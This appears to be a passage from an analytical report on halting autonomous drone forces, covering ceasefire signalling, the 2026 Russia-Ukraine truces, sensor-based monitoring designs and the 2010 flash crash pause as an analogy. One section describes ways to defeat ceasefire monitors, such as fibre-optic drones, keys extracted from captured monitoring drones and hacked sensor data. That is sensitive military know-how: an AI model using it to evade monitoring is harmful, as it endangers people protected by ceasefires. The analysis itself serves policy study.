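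Suppose each of $N$ drones makes contact at random moments, at an average rate $r$, independently of the others. After headquarters issues a stop order, an individual drone waits $1/r$ on average to receive it. To find how long the last one waits, add up the gaps between one drone receiving the order and the next. When $k$ drones are still waiting, together they make contact $k$ times as often as one drone would, so the next one receives the order after an average of $1/(kr)$. The gaps are tiny at first and grow as fewer drones remain:

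$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx \frac{\ln N + 0.58}{r}$$

For 10,000 drones that each make contact every 10 minutes on average, $\ln N$ is about 9.21, and the last drone receives the order after an average of about 98 minutes. Half the drones have it within 7 minutes, but about 500 are still without it after half an hour and about 25 after an hour. On average, 10 of the 98 minutes are spent waiting for the last drone after all the others have the order. A government that wanted to be 99 percent sure that every drone had received the order would have to wait about 138 minutes.

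The size of the force matters much less than how often the drones make contact. Ten times as many drones would add only 23 minutes, while halving the frequency of contact would double the whole wait. The worst case is a small group with poor reception. If 100 of the 10,000 drones were in a heavily jammed valley and made contact only once every two hours on average, the last of them would receive the order after more than ten hours, however well the other 9,900 were connected.

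Regular contact works much better than random contact. If each drone listened every 20 minutes on a fixed schedule and the signal always got through, the average wait would still be 10 minutes, but the longest would be 20. Jamming would block some contacts. If one in ten failed independently, on average one drone in 10,000 would still lack the order after four attempts, or 80 minutes. A limit on how long each drone may attack, like the timers in the mines off Haiphong, would stop the few that never make contact.

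### Why two sides can never be certain

So far, each side has only needed to reach its own weapons. Suppose the two forces must also agree with each other to stop, communicating over an unreliable link, and neither wants to hold its fire alone. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

Two allied generals are camped on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but either one would lose alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general then does not know whether his confirmation arrived, so he needs a confirmation in return, and so on.

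No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange could. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so he has to attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never reaches him, because otherwise his ally would attack alone. The generals could therefore leave that message out. By the same argument, they could leave out every other message, until they are supposed to attack together without having communicated at all.

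The same problem arises in a ceasefire, with "stop" in place of "attack". If two automated forces each waited until they were certain the other was about to stop, they would keep fighting indefinitely, even if both had instructions to make peace.

In practice, two sides do not need certainty. If one message in ten is lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all six copies of a message is one in a million, but jamming can block all six at once. A side can also risk stopping first. A general who attacks alone may lose his army, but a force that holds its fire alone for two minutes can often still defend itself, and it will soon see whether the other side has stopped. The problem is most serious where a short pause would be very dangerous, for example if each side believed that the first to stop would lose its launchers.

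Setting a clock time for the ceasefire avoids most of the difficulty. In 1918 the German and Allied delegates signed the armistice in the same place, so each side knew that the other had agreed. Their armies could then stop at 11:00 without exchanging messages across the front. Governments with automated forces could likewise agree on an hour over a dependable channel, and each could load it into its own weapons. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million drifts less than two seconds a day, so a drone on an eleven-hour flight could keep good enough time. An enemy could more easily deceive a drone that took its time from satellite signals.

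Each government still has to send the ceasefire time to its own drones, and those that are out of contact may miss it. Cancelling the ceasefire at the last minute would bring back the two generals problem, because one side might act on the cancellation while the other stopped. The agreement should therefore set a time after which neither side can cancel. For long flights, crews could also program an expected ceasefire time into the drones before launch, while talks were still going on. If negotiators were aiming for noon, every drone launched that morning could carry an instruction not to attack after noon. If the talks failed, the side that had done this would have wasted some drones.

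### What the rules require

US policy on autonomy in weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the ICRC. The January 2023 edition required such weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that could not do so had to break off the attack or seek further input from an operator. According to Hindustan Times, a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, so this wording may have changed.

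The 2023 rule would limit residual fire but would not guarantee that a weapon could receive a stop order. If a commander sent a drone on a six-hour patrol one minute before a ceasefire, the drone could keep attacking for six hours and still do what the commander had intended at launch. A ceasefire changes what the commander wants, but a weapon with neither a radio link nor a time limit would keep following its original orders.

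The treaty that the ICRC wants would also require timely deactivation. The ICRC argues that existing law already restricts how long these weapons can run, because anyone who uses one must make sure that every strike it could make while active will be lawful, and must allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. A commander who knows that negotiators are about to sign a ceasefire can foresee a relevant change. On that reading, an eleven-hour launch on the eve of a ceasefire would be hard to justify. This extends the ICRC's reasoning to ceasefires, though its chief concern is protecting civilians.

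In early September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a text that defined autonomous weapons and set limits on them. They had not published it by October, so outsiders could not check whether it dealt with duration or deactivation. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, described the matter before the November conference as a possible basis for a future instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says the experts had left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

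The November conference did not settle it either. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the week, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but failed to get consensus. The experts' two-year mandate includes recommending what legal status the instrument should have. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

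Two governments that wanted a ceasefire before 2028 could write limits on their drones into the ceasefire itself, since they could not rely on a new treaty to set them. The ceasefire could specify the longest flight allowed for each type of drone and an hour after which none may attack. To set these limits, each government would have to tell the other how far and how long its drones can fly, which armies usually keep secret during a war.

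## Short truces in Ukraine and the plans to monitor a longer one

Russia and Ukraine both accepted short truces at Orthodox Easter, from 9 to 11 May, and around the town of Oleshky in late October 2026. Both armies could know each truce's start time by the day before, so late orders probably explain little of the firing that continued. It was much harder to establish who had broken a truce, or even what counted as breaking it. The international mission that monitored their previous ceasefire left in 2022, and two research institutes have since designed a successor that would rely heavily on sensors.

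### Easter and May

Vladimir Putin announced a 32-hour Easter truce, from 4 p.m. Moscow time on 11 April to the end of 12 April. Ukraine said it would observe the truce but would retaliate if Russia did not. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia violates Easter ceasefire almost 11,000 times, Ukraine says* (2026), Ukraine's General Staff counted 10,721 Russian violations, most of them strikes by short-range drones, but recorded no missile strikes, air strikes or long-range drone attacks. ABC Color's *Ucrania dice que Rusia violó el alto el fuego de la Pascua* (2026) reports that Russia said its own troops had strictly observed the truce and accused Ukraine of 6,558 violations.

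Ukraine and Russia each declared a truce in May before agreeing to a joint one. Ukraine's began on 6 May, and Russia's was for 8 and 9 May. On 8 May President Trump announced that both had agreed to a truce from 9 to 11 May. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said on 10 May that Russia had refrained from large air and missile attacks but was still assaulting parts of the front line. *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports his statement and Russia's accusations.

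Long-range fire was far lighter than usual during the truce, but it did not stop completely. Bulin's *Despite the ceasefire, fighting continues on the front* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian air force counted 27 strike drones on the night of 9–10 May, and Enikos.gr's *Ουκρανία* (2026) mentions a ballistic missile fired from Crimea. In April, Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine, Russia renew drone strikes after Easter truce* (2026) described barrages of hundreds of Russian drones almost every night.

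The figures in the table are each side's claims about the other. No neutral observer has verified them.

| Period | Ukraine's claims about Russia | Russia's claims about Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Easter truce, 32 hours | 10,721 violations: 9,035 short-range drone strikes, 1,567 artillery attacks, 119 assaults | 6,558 violations, including 5,844 drone strikes |
| First hours of Russia's own truce, 8 May | More than 850 drone strikes and over 140 other strikes | 1,365 violations, including 887 drone strikes |
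| First day of the agreed truce, 9–10 May | 7,704 attack drones, 2,021 shellings, 147 clashes | 16,071 violations, including 6,331 drone strikes |

The Russian figures for Easter come from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Defense Ministry Recorded 6,558 Violations of Easter Truce by Ukraine* (2026). *Russia, Ukraine accuse each other of violating Victory Day ceasefire* (Butun, 2026) gives both sides' figures for 8 May, and *Moscow claims 16,071 Ukrainian truce violations in 24 hours* (Teslova, 2026) gives the Russian figures for the next day.

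Both truces stopped most long-range strikes, but short-range fighting continued. One likely reason is that headquarters control long-range weapons closely, and a missile strike on a city is hard to excuse. At the front, many crews on both sides fly small drones within range of each other, and any crew can describe its strike as a response to an attack. Zelensky said in May that his troops were responding to attacks, and Russia's defence ministry said the same of Russian troops. Neither truce ever reached the point where every unit had stopped firing.

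Long-range attacks resumed as soon as the May truce ended. The Ukrainian air force counted 216 drones that night, according to The Straits Times' *Russia strikes Ukraine with drones as ceasefire ends, Ukrainian officials say*. But its count began at 1500 GMT on 11 May, six hours before the truce expired at 2100 GMT (Butun (2026), *Zelenskyy claims Russia launched over 200 drones overnight, ending 'partial ceasefire'*). Some of the drones may have been launched during the truce to arrive after it, which would be a violation only if the agreement covered launches as well as impacts.

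### The trouble with counting violations

Suppose a Russian drone hits a trench, Ukrainian troops respond with mortar fire, and Russian artillery fires back. Ukraine counts two Russian violations and treats its own fire as self-defence, while Russia counts one Ukrainian violation and calls its artillery fire retaliation. Both sides can be honest, but their counts don't show who started the exchange.

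The totals also depend on what the armies count. Ukraine's Easter figure counts an infantry assault the same as a single small drone. Russia reported 16,071 violations for one day in May, but the attacks and drone strikes that Teslova lists add up to only 7,007. Even with the 57 drones the ministry said it had shot down, about 9,000 violations remain unexplained. Butun (2026), in *Russia accuses Ukraine of violating ceasefire, killing 25 during 4 day-truce*, reports a later Russian total of 30,383 for 8 to 11 May, which includes a day before the agreed truce began.

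Reports from the front also reach headquarters late. Ukraine had counted 7,696 violations by 10 p.m. on Easter Sunday, two hours before the truce ended, and its final figure was 3,025 higher. If all the extra violations happened in those two hours, Russian fire rose to about six times its earlier average. Late reporting is a simpler explanation, although fire could have surged, since armies also attacked until the last minute in 1918. Russia's figures show a similar jump. It had counted 1,971 violations by 8 a.m. on Sunday and added 4,587 for the remaining 16 hours, although it said Ukrainian fire had slackened during the day.

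The Institute for the Study of War used a source outside both armies, NASA satellites that detect fires, and found that fighting kept declining on 11 May but did not stop, according to Fakti.bg's *Three-day Russia-Ukraine ceasefire passes with violations* (2026). This suggests that the truce had some effect at the front as well. But the satellites cannot identify who started a fire, and a small drone may kill someone without causing a fire large enough to detect.

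### A truce for one kind of target

In October Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", but the Kremlin said talks about one were continuing. Zelensky said that Ukraine had not attacked Russian refineries or other energy sites for two days but that Russia had kept attacking Ukraine's, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Holds Off Refinery Attacks for Second Day After Trump Ceasefire Claim* (2026). Russia reported intercepting 604 Ukrainian drones in one night during that period.

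Under such a truce, a drone flight is a violation only if the drone is heading for an energy site, and an observer may not know that until it arrives. For an autonomous drone, that information is in its list of permitted targets, which is one of the instructions negotiators would have to compare beforehand.

### Oleshky

About 2,000 civilians were trapped without enough food or medical care in Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the Dnipro River from the Ukrainian-held city of Kherson. According to The Insider's *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky ahead of planned civilian evacuation* (2026), a local ceasefire began at 3 a.m. Kyiv time on 27 October so that crews could clear the roads of explosives, deliver aid and evacuate those who wanted to leave. It lasted almost six days. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Russia used Oleshky ceasefire to reinforce positions* calls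 it the longest local pause since the full-scale invasion of 2022. Nearly 800 people left, according to the US first lady, Melania Trump, who had brokered the truce.

Fighting continued elsewhere during the six-day ceasefire in Oleshky. CBS News' *Residents evacuated from Russian-occupied Oleshky during U.S.-brokered ceasefire* reports that a Russian strike killed at least 14 people at a railway station in Dnipro that week. Russia launched 433 drones at Ukraine on the last night of the truce, according to the Ukrainian air force's count in UA.News' *Six-day ceasefire in Oleshky ends without extension*. A Ukrainian official said Russia had refused to extend the truce.

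Russia's human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, who had negotiated the details with her Ukrainian counterpart, Dmytro Lubinets, said that nobody had reported any violations, according to The Moscow Times' *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says* (2026). Lubinets said the same. Ukraine's military disagreed. The agreement had also banned large movements of troops and equipment, and officers quoted in Hodunova's *What Russia's military buildup during Oleshky ceasefire could mean for Kherson Oblast* (2026) said that Russia had rotated its units, strengthened its positions and brought in ammunition. One brigade put the reinforcements at 1,000 soldiers. The governor of the Kherson region said that Russia had restored in days what Ukraine had taken about a year to destroy, according to Altman's *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire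 In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* (2026).

If the military is right, the firing largely stopped during the Oleshky truce, but one side still gained a lot by cheating. The officers also accused Russia of flying reconnaissance drones over the Ukrainian bank. But the published footage of Russian vehicles came from drones flown by Ukraine's own 34th Marine Brigade, so the other side can easily dismiss it. Footage from a neutral camera on the roads into Oleshky would have been more persuasive.

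Mines were another gap in the truce. A Ukrainian press officer told Hodunova that Russian drones had scattered mines before the ceasefire began and that one of these mines killed a soldier in Kherson.

### Two designs for a longer ceasefire

At the end of November a general ceasefire was still not close. Zelensky said that Ukraine was ready for one along the current front line, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. He has also said that Russia declined to discuss a truce at talks in the United Arab Emirates, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Once Again Refuses to Discuss Ceasefire in Talks With Ukraine*. Plans for monitoring a ceasefire are further along than the negotiations to reach one.

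Kemp (2026) sets out monitoring options in *Enabling Peace*, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports. He assumes a line of contact more than 1,000 kilometres long and a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide, so monitors would have to watch at least 15,000 square kilometres, some of it heavily mined. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) present RAND's design in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*. Their conflict line is about 3,300 kilometres long because it includes the sea and Ukraine's northern borders. Past peacekeeping missions used about 100 people per kilometre, a ratio that would require some 330,000 peacekeepers here. They call this number impossible and propose using sensors in place of most of the peacekeepers.

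Both designs combine several layers of sensors, because each type misses something:

- Satellites and long-range drones would watch the areas well behind the front, where an army would gather for an attack.
- Balloons on cables (aerostats) would carry cameras and radar over forests and towns for long periods.
- Cameras on masts would cover crossings and important buildings, with thermal sensors for use at night.
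- Acoustic and seismic sensors would pick up explosions across the whole zone, including places with no camera.

Acoustic sensors can locate a blast by comparing when its sound reaches each of them. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one sensor registers an explosion three seconds before another, the blast was about a kilometre closer to the first. With several sensors, an analyst can work out a single position.

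Continuous drone coverage requires many flights. According to Kemp, medium-range drones can fly for up to six hours and long-range ones for 20 hours or more. Keeping one drone in the air at all times for every 50 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre line would take 20 drones at a time. That means 80 flights a day with six-hour drones or 24 with 20-hour drones. These figures don't allow for bad weather or travel to and from base.

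Neither army would fly drones in the buffer zone, or at least not below an agreed height such as 3,000 metres. Each would also pull its jammers and air defences back far enough that they would not interfere with the monitors' drones. The monitors would have a few reserved radio channels, which Kemp calls green lanes. Receivers around the edge of the zone would listen for transmissions on any other channels.

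Kemp takes up a proposal by the analyst Benjamin Cook that every authorised drone should broadcast a rapidly changing digital signature, so that the monitors' drones can be distinguished from intruders. Kemp does not specify the cryptography, but each drone could use a secret key to sign its position and the current time every few seconds. A receiver would check the signature against a list of authorised drones that both armies can read. If an intruder recorded a genuine signature and replayed it a minute later, the signed time would be out of date.

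Kemp suggests keeping the list on a blockchain and says this would make signatures hard to fake. The secret key would be the main protection against forgery, but the shared record would prevent either army from quietly adding a drone to the list.

All the data would go to a joint centre. Charap and colleagues want software there to combine the sensor feeds and a commission of Russian and Ukrainian officers to settle disputes. Kemp adds that a neutral third party should help analyse the data and that the centre could be in another country.

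### Following one unidentified drone

Suppose a small quadcopter enters the buffer zone at 2 a.m. and flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards an observation post five kilometres inside. It will arrive in three minutes.

A receiver at the edge of the zone picks up the drone's video signal on an unreserved channel. Radar detects a moving object in the same place. The software finds no valid signature and raises an alarm. A thermal camera turns towards the object, and a monitor sees a quadcopter with something slung underneath it. This might take a minute if everything works.

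Kemp thinks the monitors are unlikely to have a mandate to enforce the ceasefire by shooting drones down, but they might be allowed to jam this one. They would block the channel the drone is using and leave the green lanes open for their own aircraft. The operator would lose the picture, and the drone would crash in a field. If jamming failed, the post would have to rely on nets, or on the anti-drone guns and interceptors that Kemp says monitors may need to protect themselves.

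Attribution takes much longer. The centre lines up the radar track, the radio recordings and the video by time. If two receivers each measured the direction of the operator's control signal, the signal came from roughly where the two lines cross, though its source may be a relay rather than the operator. A monitor and an officer from each army drive out together to examine the wreckage. The parts may not show which army was responsible, because both armies buy some of the same parts from the same shops.

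Artillery is easier to trace than drones because a shell follows a predictable curve, so radar can track part of its flight and calculate where the gun was. Charap and colleagues suggest mounting such radars on aerostats over the open steppe. A drone can change course in flight. One that enters from the Russian side may have taken off there, or a crew on the Ukrainian side may have flown it in a loop to make Russia look guilty. The reverse is just as possible.

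The commission then has to decide what to do. If Russia admits that one of its crews flew the drone without permission, the matter can end with a punishment. If Russia denies it, the monitors can publish their evidence and the organisation behind the mission can apply political pressure. Charap and colleagues want the agreement to set penalties in advance.

The drone took three minutes, but the investigation may take several days, during which both armies would have to hold their fire. Two automated forces programmed to respond immediately to any attack would have restarted the war before the jeep left.

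### Ways to defeat the system

Some drones would not trigger the radio receivers because they give off no radio signal for the monitors to detect or jam. These include drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable and drones with no link, like the one at Zaporizhzhia. Radar, microphones and cameras can still pick them up, but small drones that fly low are difficult to spot, and the monitors would have fewer ways to stop one. A fibre-optic cable stays on the ground after the flight, so investigators can follow it back towards the operator.

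The signature would also fail if an army captured a monitoring drone, extracted its key and put it in an armed one, because the signature only proves that a drone holds a valid key. A missing signature does not identify who sent a drone, and it may not even mean that the drone is unauthorised, because radios break. If the monitors made 2,000 flights a day and one flight in 1,000 had a faulty transmitter, they would get two false alarms a day. If a real intruder came once every two days, four alarms in five would be false, and most of the drones destroyed by a system that automatically shot down every drone without a signature would be the monitors' own.

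The armies might also attack the sensors or the data. Kemp worries that one side could hack the system to hide its own violations or discredit the other side, and he proposes watermarking images and keeping strict records of who has handled each file. He would probably leave cyberattacks out of the ceasefire agreement because they are hard to monitor and would complicate an already complex text, but he concedes that this creates ambiguity. Leaving them out would be difficult with automated forces, since a cyberattack on a command network could block an order to stop.

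### The OSCE mission and the research on compliance

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, monitored the earlier war in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. Its mission used patrols, cameras and drones to observe the ceasefire under the Minsk agreements, which never brought a lasting end to the fighting.

Combatants shot at the mission's cameras and drones and interfered with its drones in flight. Kemp, drawing on a study by Alexander Hug, the mission's former deputy head, suggests they wanted to stop the observers from seeing. The parties also suspected that monitoring was a cover for gathering intelligence. This suspicion is hard to remove, because a camera that can show whether tanks have withdrawn also shows where they are.

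According to Charap and colleagues, the mission also had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, and the Minsk agreements had no mechanism for judging incidents or penalising them. Better equipment would not have fixed this. The agreements also did not define the security zone by coordinates. Kemp adds that when monitors publish lists of violations without naming the culprit, each side picks out the entries that suit it. He quotes Hug's conclusion that more information does not automatically produce more compliance unless the parties have also agreed on attribution and follow-up.

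*Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?*, a 2023 article by the researchers Valerie Sticher and Aly Verjee, examines whether sensors improve compliance. Kemp describes its method as a conceptual framework built around signalling, meaning what each party's conduct under observation tells others about its intentions. A party that accepts monitoring which makes cheating harder shows that it is serious about complying, since the same monitoring would put a party planning to cheat at a disadvantage. But Sticher and Verjee also describe violations that a party commits because monitors will see them, as a message to the third party.

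Verjee went further in a 2025 article, arguing that surveillance can motivate new violence. In Kemp's summary, parties often think that attacking a sensor has milder consequences for them than obstructing a person, and they do it to test how the monitors will react. They may also refuse to accept responsibility for any violation that no sensor recorded. The attacks on the OSCE's equipment fit these arguments about how sensors could backfire, but the arguments do not show how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

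That would be hard to measure from violation counts. Suppose there are 100 violations a day and patrols detect 20 percent of them, so the monitors report 20. Then the monitors install sensors, which deter some violations and raise the detection rate to 80 percent. The true number falls to 60, but the monitors report 48, more than twice as many as before.

The evidence for monitoring in general is better. Charap and colleagues reviewed the research on ceasefires after wars between states and found that third-party monitoring is associated with more durable peace. Selection may explain part of this association, because governments that intend to keep a ceasefire are more willing to let monitors in. Most of that monitoring was also done by human observers, since remote sensors are still new to ceasefire monitoring.

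Even so, the practical case for the sensors is strong. Many violations happen at night, when patrols see little, and thermal cameras work in the dark. A drone can fly over a minefield that no patrol could safely cross. An army bringing 1,000 soldiers forward has to move them along roads, and a neutral drone that stays up for 20 hours would make this much harder to do unnoticed. Kemp also points out that each side has a selfish reason to accept sensors on its own side of the line, because they are most likely to detect the other side's violations.

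He insists that sensors should supplement human monitors, not replace them, partly because drones have terrorised people near the front for years and a person can explain what a new one is doing. He recommends starting with local or humanitarian truces. Oleshky would have been a good place for a trial, since it was one town with a few roads and a ban on troop movements that the two sides had agreed to and still dispute.

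### What sensors can show about an automated force

Sensors outside a weapon can detect where it is and whether it fires. Suppose an agreement requires an army to store 500 attack drones in a warehouse. Kemp suggests surrounding such a site with sensors that would detect anything moving in or out. Monitors could count the drones on arrival, and an alarm would then alert them if one left. Radar might detect a launch, and acoustic sensors could locate an explosion. These methods are enough to check a fairly demanding ceasefire, as long as its terms concern only where weapons are and whether they fire.

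The same sensors cannot show what the drones are set to do next, because that depends on their software. One drone patrolling legally behind the line may be set to return to base, while another on the same kind of patrol may be set to cross the border when it receives a certain signal.

The same is true of soldiers' intentions, but soldiers usually have to prepare in ways that others can see. At Oleshky, according to the governor, the Russians brought in food, generators and fuel and searched the town for basements where drone operators could hide. An automated force already in position would need much less preparation. Its owner could change every drone's targets over a data cable in seconds, and the monitors would have to inspect the software to find out.

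## The five-second trading pause of 6 May 2010

Automated traders on financial exchanges buy and sell in thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to review each trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, they drove American share prices down several percent within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds without anyone giving an order, and the contract's price recovered. This machine-speed stop worked, but under conditions that armies would find hard to reproduce.

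### How the selling built up

The contract was the E-mini S&P 500 future, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell these contracts as insurance, because the sale makes money if the index falls.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

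Heavy trading, usually a sign of plenty of buyers, was misleading that afternoon because fast automated traders were buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. In the 14 seconds to 14:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200. All of these trades counted towards the program's target. If they raised the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next minute instead of 4,500, even with no new buyers. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

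CME Group, which owns the exchange, described the last moments before the pause in its chief executive's evidence to the regulators, *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). Many traders had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That triggered others, which pushed it to 1,059, and another order for 150 there pushed it to 1,056. These last six points of the fall took five thousandths of a second, and more stop orders were about to trigger.

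### Five seconds without trades

At 14:45:28 a function called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was set to do this if stop orders would move the price by more than six points, about half a percent. During the pause the exchange matched no buyers with sellers, but traders could still change or cancel their orders and enter new ones, except orders to trade at whatever price was available. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097.

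The mutual fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 14:51, while the price was rising. The pause therefore worked even though the biggest seller stayed in the market, because it gave other traders time to notice that the contracts were cheap and enter orders to buy them.

In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed. The company had a reason to praise its own software, but the CFTC and SEC staff also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Nobody can know how far the price would have fallen otherwise, but the pause interrupted a chain of stop orders, and the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

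### The shares that kept falling

Many individual shares, which traded on several exchanges, kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 14:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the E-mini reached its low. The New York Stock Exchange had switched Accenture to a slower form of trading at 14:46:10, but the other exchanges had not. Donohue thought sell orders had moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. His times fit this explanation for Accenture and Procter & Gamble, but 3M hit its low nearly five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in it.

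The CFTC and SEC staff also found that many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices fell so suddenly, so that people could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but unlike the single pause that had steadied the futures market, these separate pauses made the share market worse by leaving some shares with almost no serious buyers. Sell orders then matched placeholder bids as low as a penny, and a few buyers paid placeholder prices of $100,000 a share. Firms had posted these quotes without expecting to trade at them.

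The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, all at least 60 percent away from a reference price. The sale of a share with a $50 reference price would therefore be cancelled at $20 but not at $21. CME cancelled no trades in its markets.

### The halts now in force

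A market-wide halt already existed in 2010, but it did not trigger. According to Donohue, the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 percent at a time of day when only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading. Under the present rules, a 7 or 13 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 15:25. A 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day.

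The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined the four halts that these rules produced in March 2020. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm's note, cites rules that extend a market-wide halt beyond the main exchanges to over-the-counter trading and a futures exchange. This leaves traders fewer places to keep selling during a halt.

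Regulators also had to coordinate halts in individual shares. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, described the regulators' first scheme to Congress in 2010. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes, and all the markets would be notified at the same time. The exchange that listed the share started the halt, so the others did not have to measure the price move themselves and risk disagreeing. Price limits for each share have since replaced this scheme.

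### The same conditions in war

In an article republished in 2018 by his think tank, CNAS, Scharre wrote that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". One reason, according to Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), is that a stock exchange has an authority above the traders that can enforce common rules, and international politics has none. Altmann and Sauer credit the 2010 halt to circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities, but the exchange's own software stopped trading in the E-mini. Every order for the contract went through the exchange's computers, so the exchange could impose the pause on all traders by not matching their orders.

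No computer handles both sides' attacks in a war. Each government could require its own weapons to get permission from a central system before attacking, but that system would not cover the enemy's weapons or any of the government's own that were out of contact. It might not cover allied militias either, like the Iraqi groups that Iran apparently did not tell to stop in April 2026.

CME had also set the six-point limit and the length of the pause before the crisis. Two governments could agree on such a rule in peacetime, but they would need a trigger that both could measure. Everyone on an exchange sees the same price. Suppose two armies agree to pause whenever more than 50 weapons cross the line between them in a minute. If one side's radar counts 52 and the other's counts 48, the first side holds its fire and the second keeps attacking. Russia and Ukraine's reports of truce violations in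 2026 suggest that agreeing on a count would be difficult. A losing side could also fire enough weapons to trigger a pause and avoid defeat.

The exchange's pause stopped every E-mini trader at the same instant, so nobody could gain by stopping last. Two armies could try to copy the later scheme for shares by having a neutral monitoring centre make the measurement and signal both to pause. But an exchange that ignored a halt would have to answer to its regulator, while an army could ignore or jam the signal. If the signal reached only one army, the result would resemble the share market in 2010, where some systems stopped and others went on selling.

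Traders lost very little by waiting five seconds. In war, weapons already in flight would keep moving during a pause. A missile travelling at two kilometres a second would cover ten kilometres in five seconds, so neither side could safely switch off its defences. Five seconds would also be too short to investigate an apparent attack. Altmann and Sauer point out that people had time to recognise false alarms during the Cold War because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. A ten-minute pause would give commanders a similar chance, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could move almost 17 kilometres in that time. The agreement would have to restrict movement as well as attacks, or one side could use the pause to improve its position.

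Traders could also make money by reversing the fall, since anyone who bought at 1,056 was soon ahead. A pause in fighting doesn't attract anyone in the same way. It would help most if neither government had wanted the escalation, because both would then have a reason to use the time to call it off. If one of them had escalated on purpose, fighting would probably resume as soon as the pause ended.

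The exchanges could also reverse the worst share trades afterwards. Governments can return captured ships, as the Treaty of Ghent required, but they cannot undo the destruction of a target or the deaths of the people in it. The E-mini fell by more than 5 percent before CME's software paused trading, and it recovered most of that loss within minutes. A military pause would have to begin much earlier, with less evidence that anything had gone wrong, so there would be more false alarms.

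### Proposals for a military pause

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes adapting circuit breakers to military AI systems to prevent accidental escalation. A government that built one into its own command system would have a single operator for its own weapons. The circuit breaker would not bind the enemy, but a one-sided pause can still be useful. Altmann and Sauer describe two booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The price increases ended after just one of the sellers intervened.

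The same could happen with two forces that attack only in reply. Suppose each answers every ten attacks with twelve. After an initial ten attacks, the tenth reply contains about 62:

$$10 \times 1.2^{10} \approx 62$$

If one side's software needs an officer's approval for any reply of more than 30 attacks, and that side is due to send the seventh reply, of about 36, the exchange stops there. That side has to absorb the sixth reply, about 30 attacks, without answering immediately. This could end an accidental spiral without any agreement between the governments. However, an enemy who discovered the limit could launch 26 weapons at once, knowing that the automatic reply would contain 31 and have to wait for an officer.

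A hotline could help both sides stop at the same time. Altmann and Sauer mention the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Leaders would be much too slow to interrupt two automated forces, but they could use the minutes after an automatic pause began to explain what had happened and agree to extend the pause. A data link between the two command systems could carry a pause request within seconds. Each side would have to be sure that the request was genuine and then decide whether to comply.

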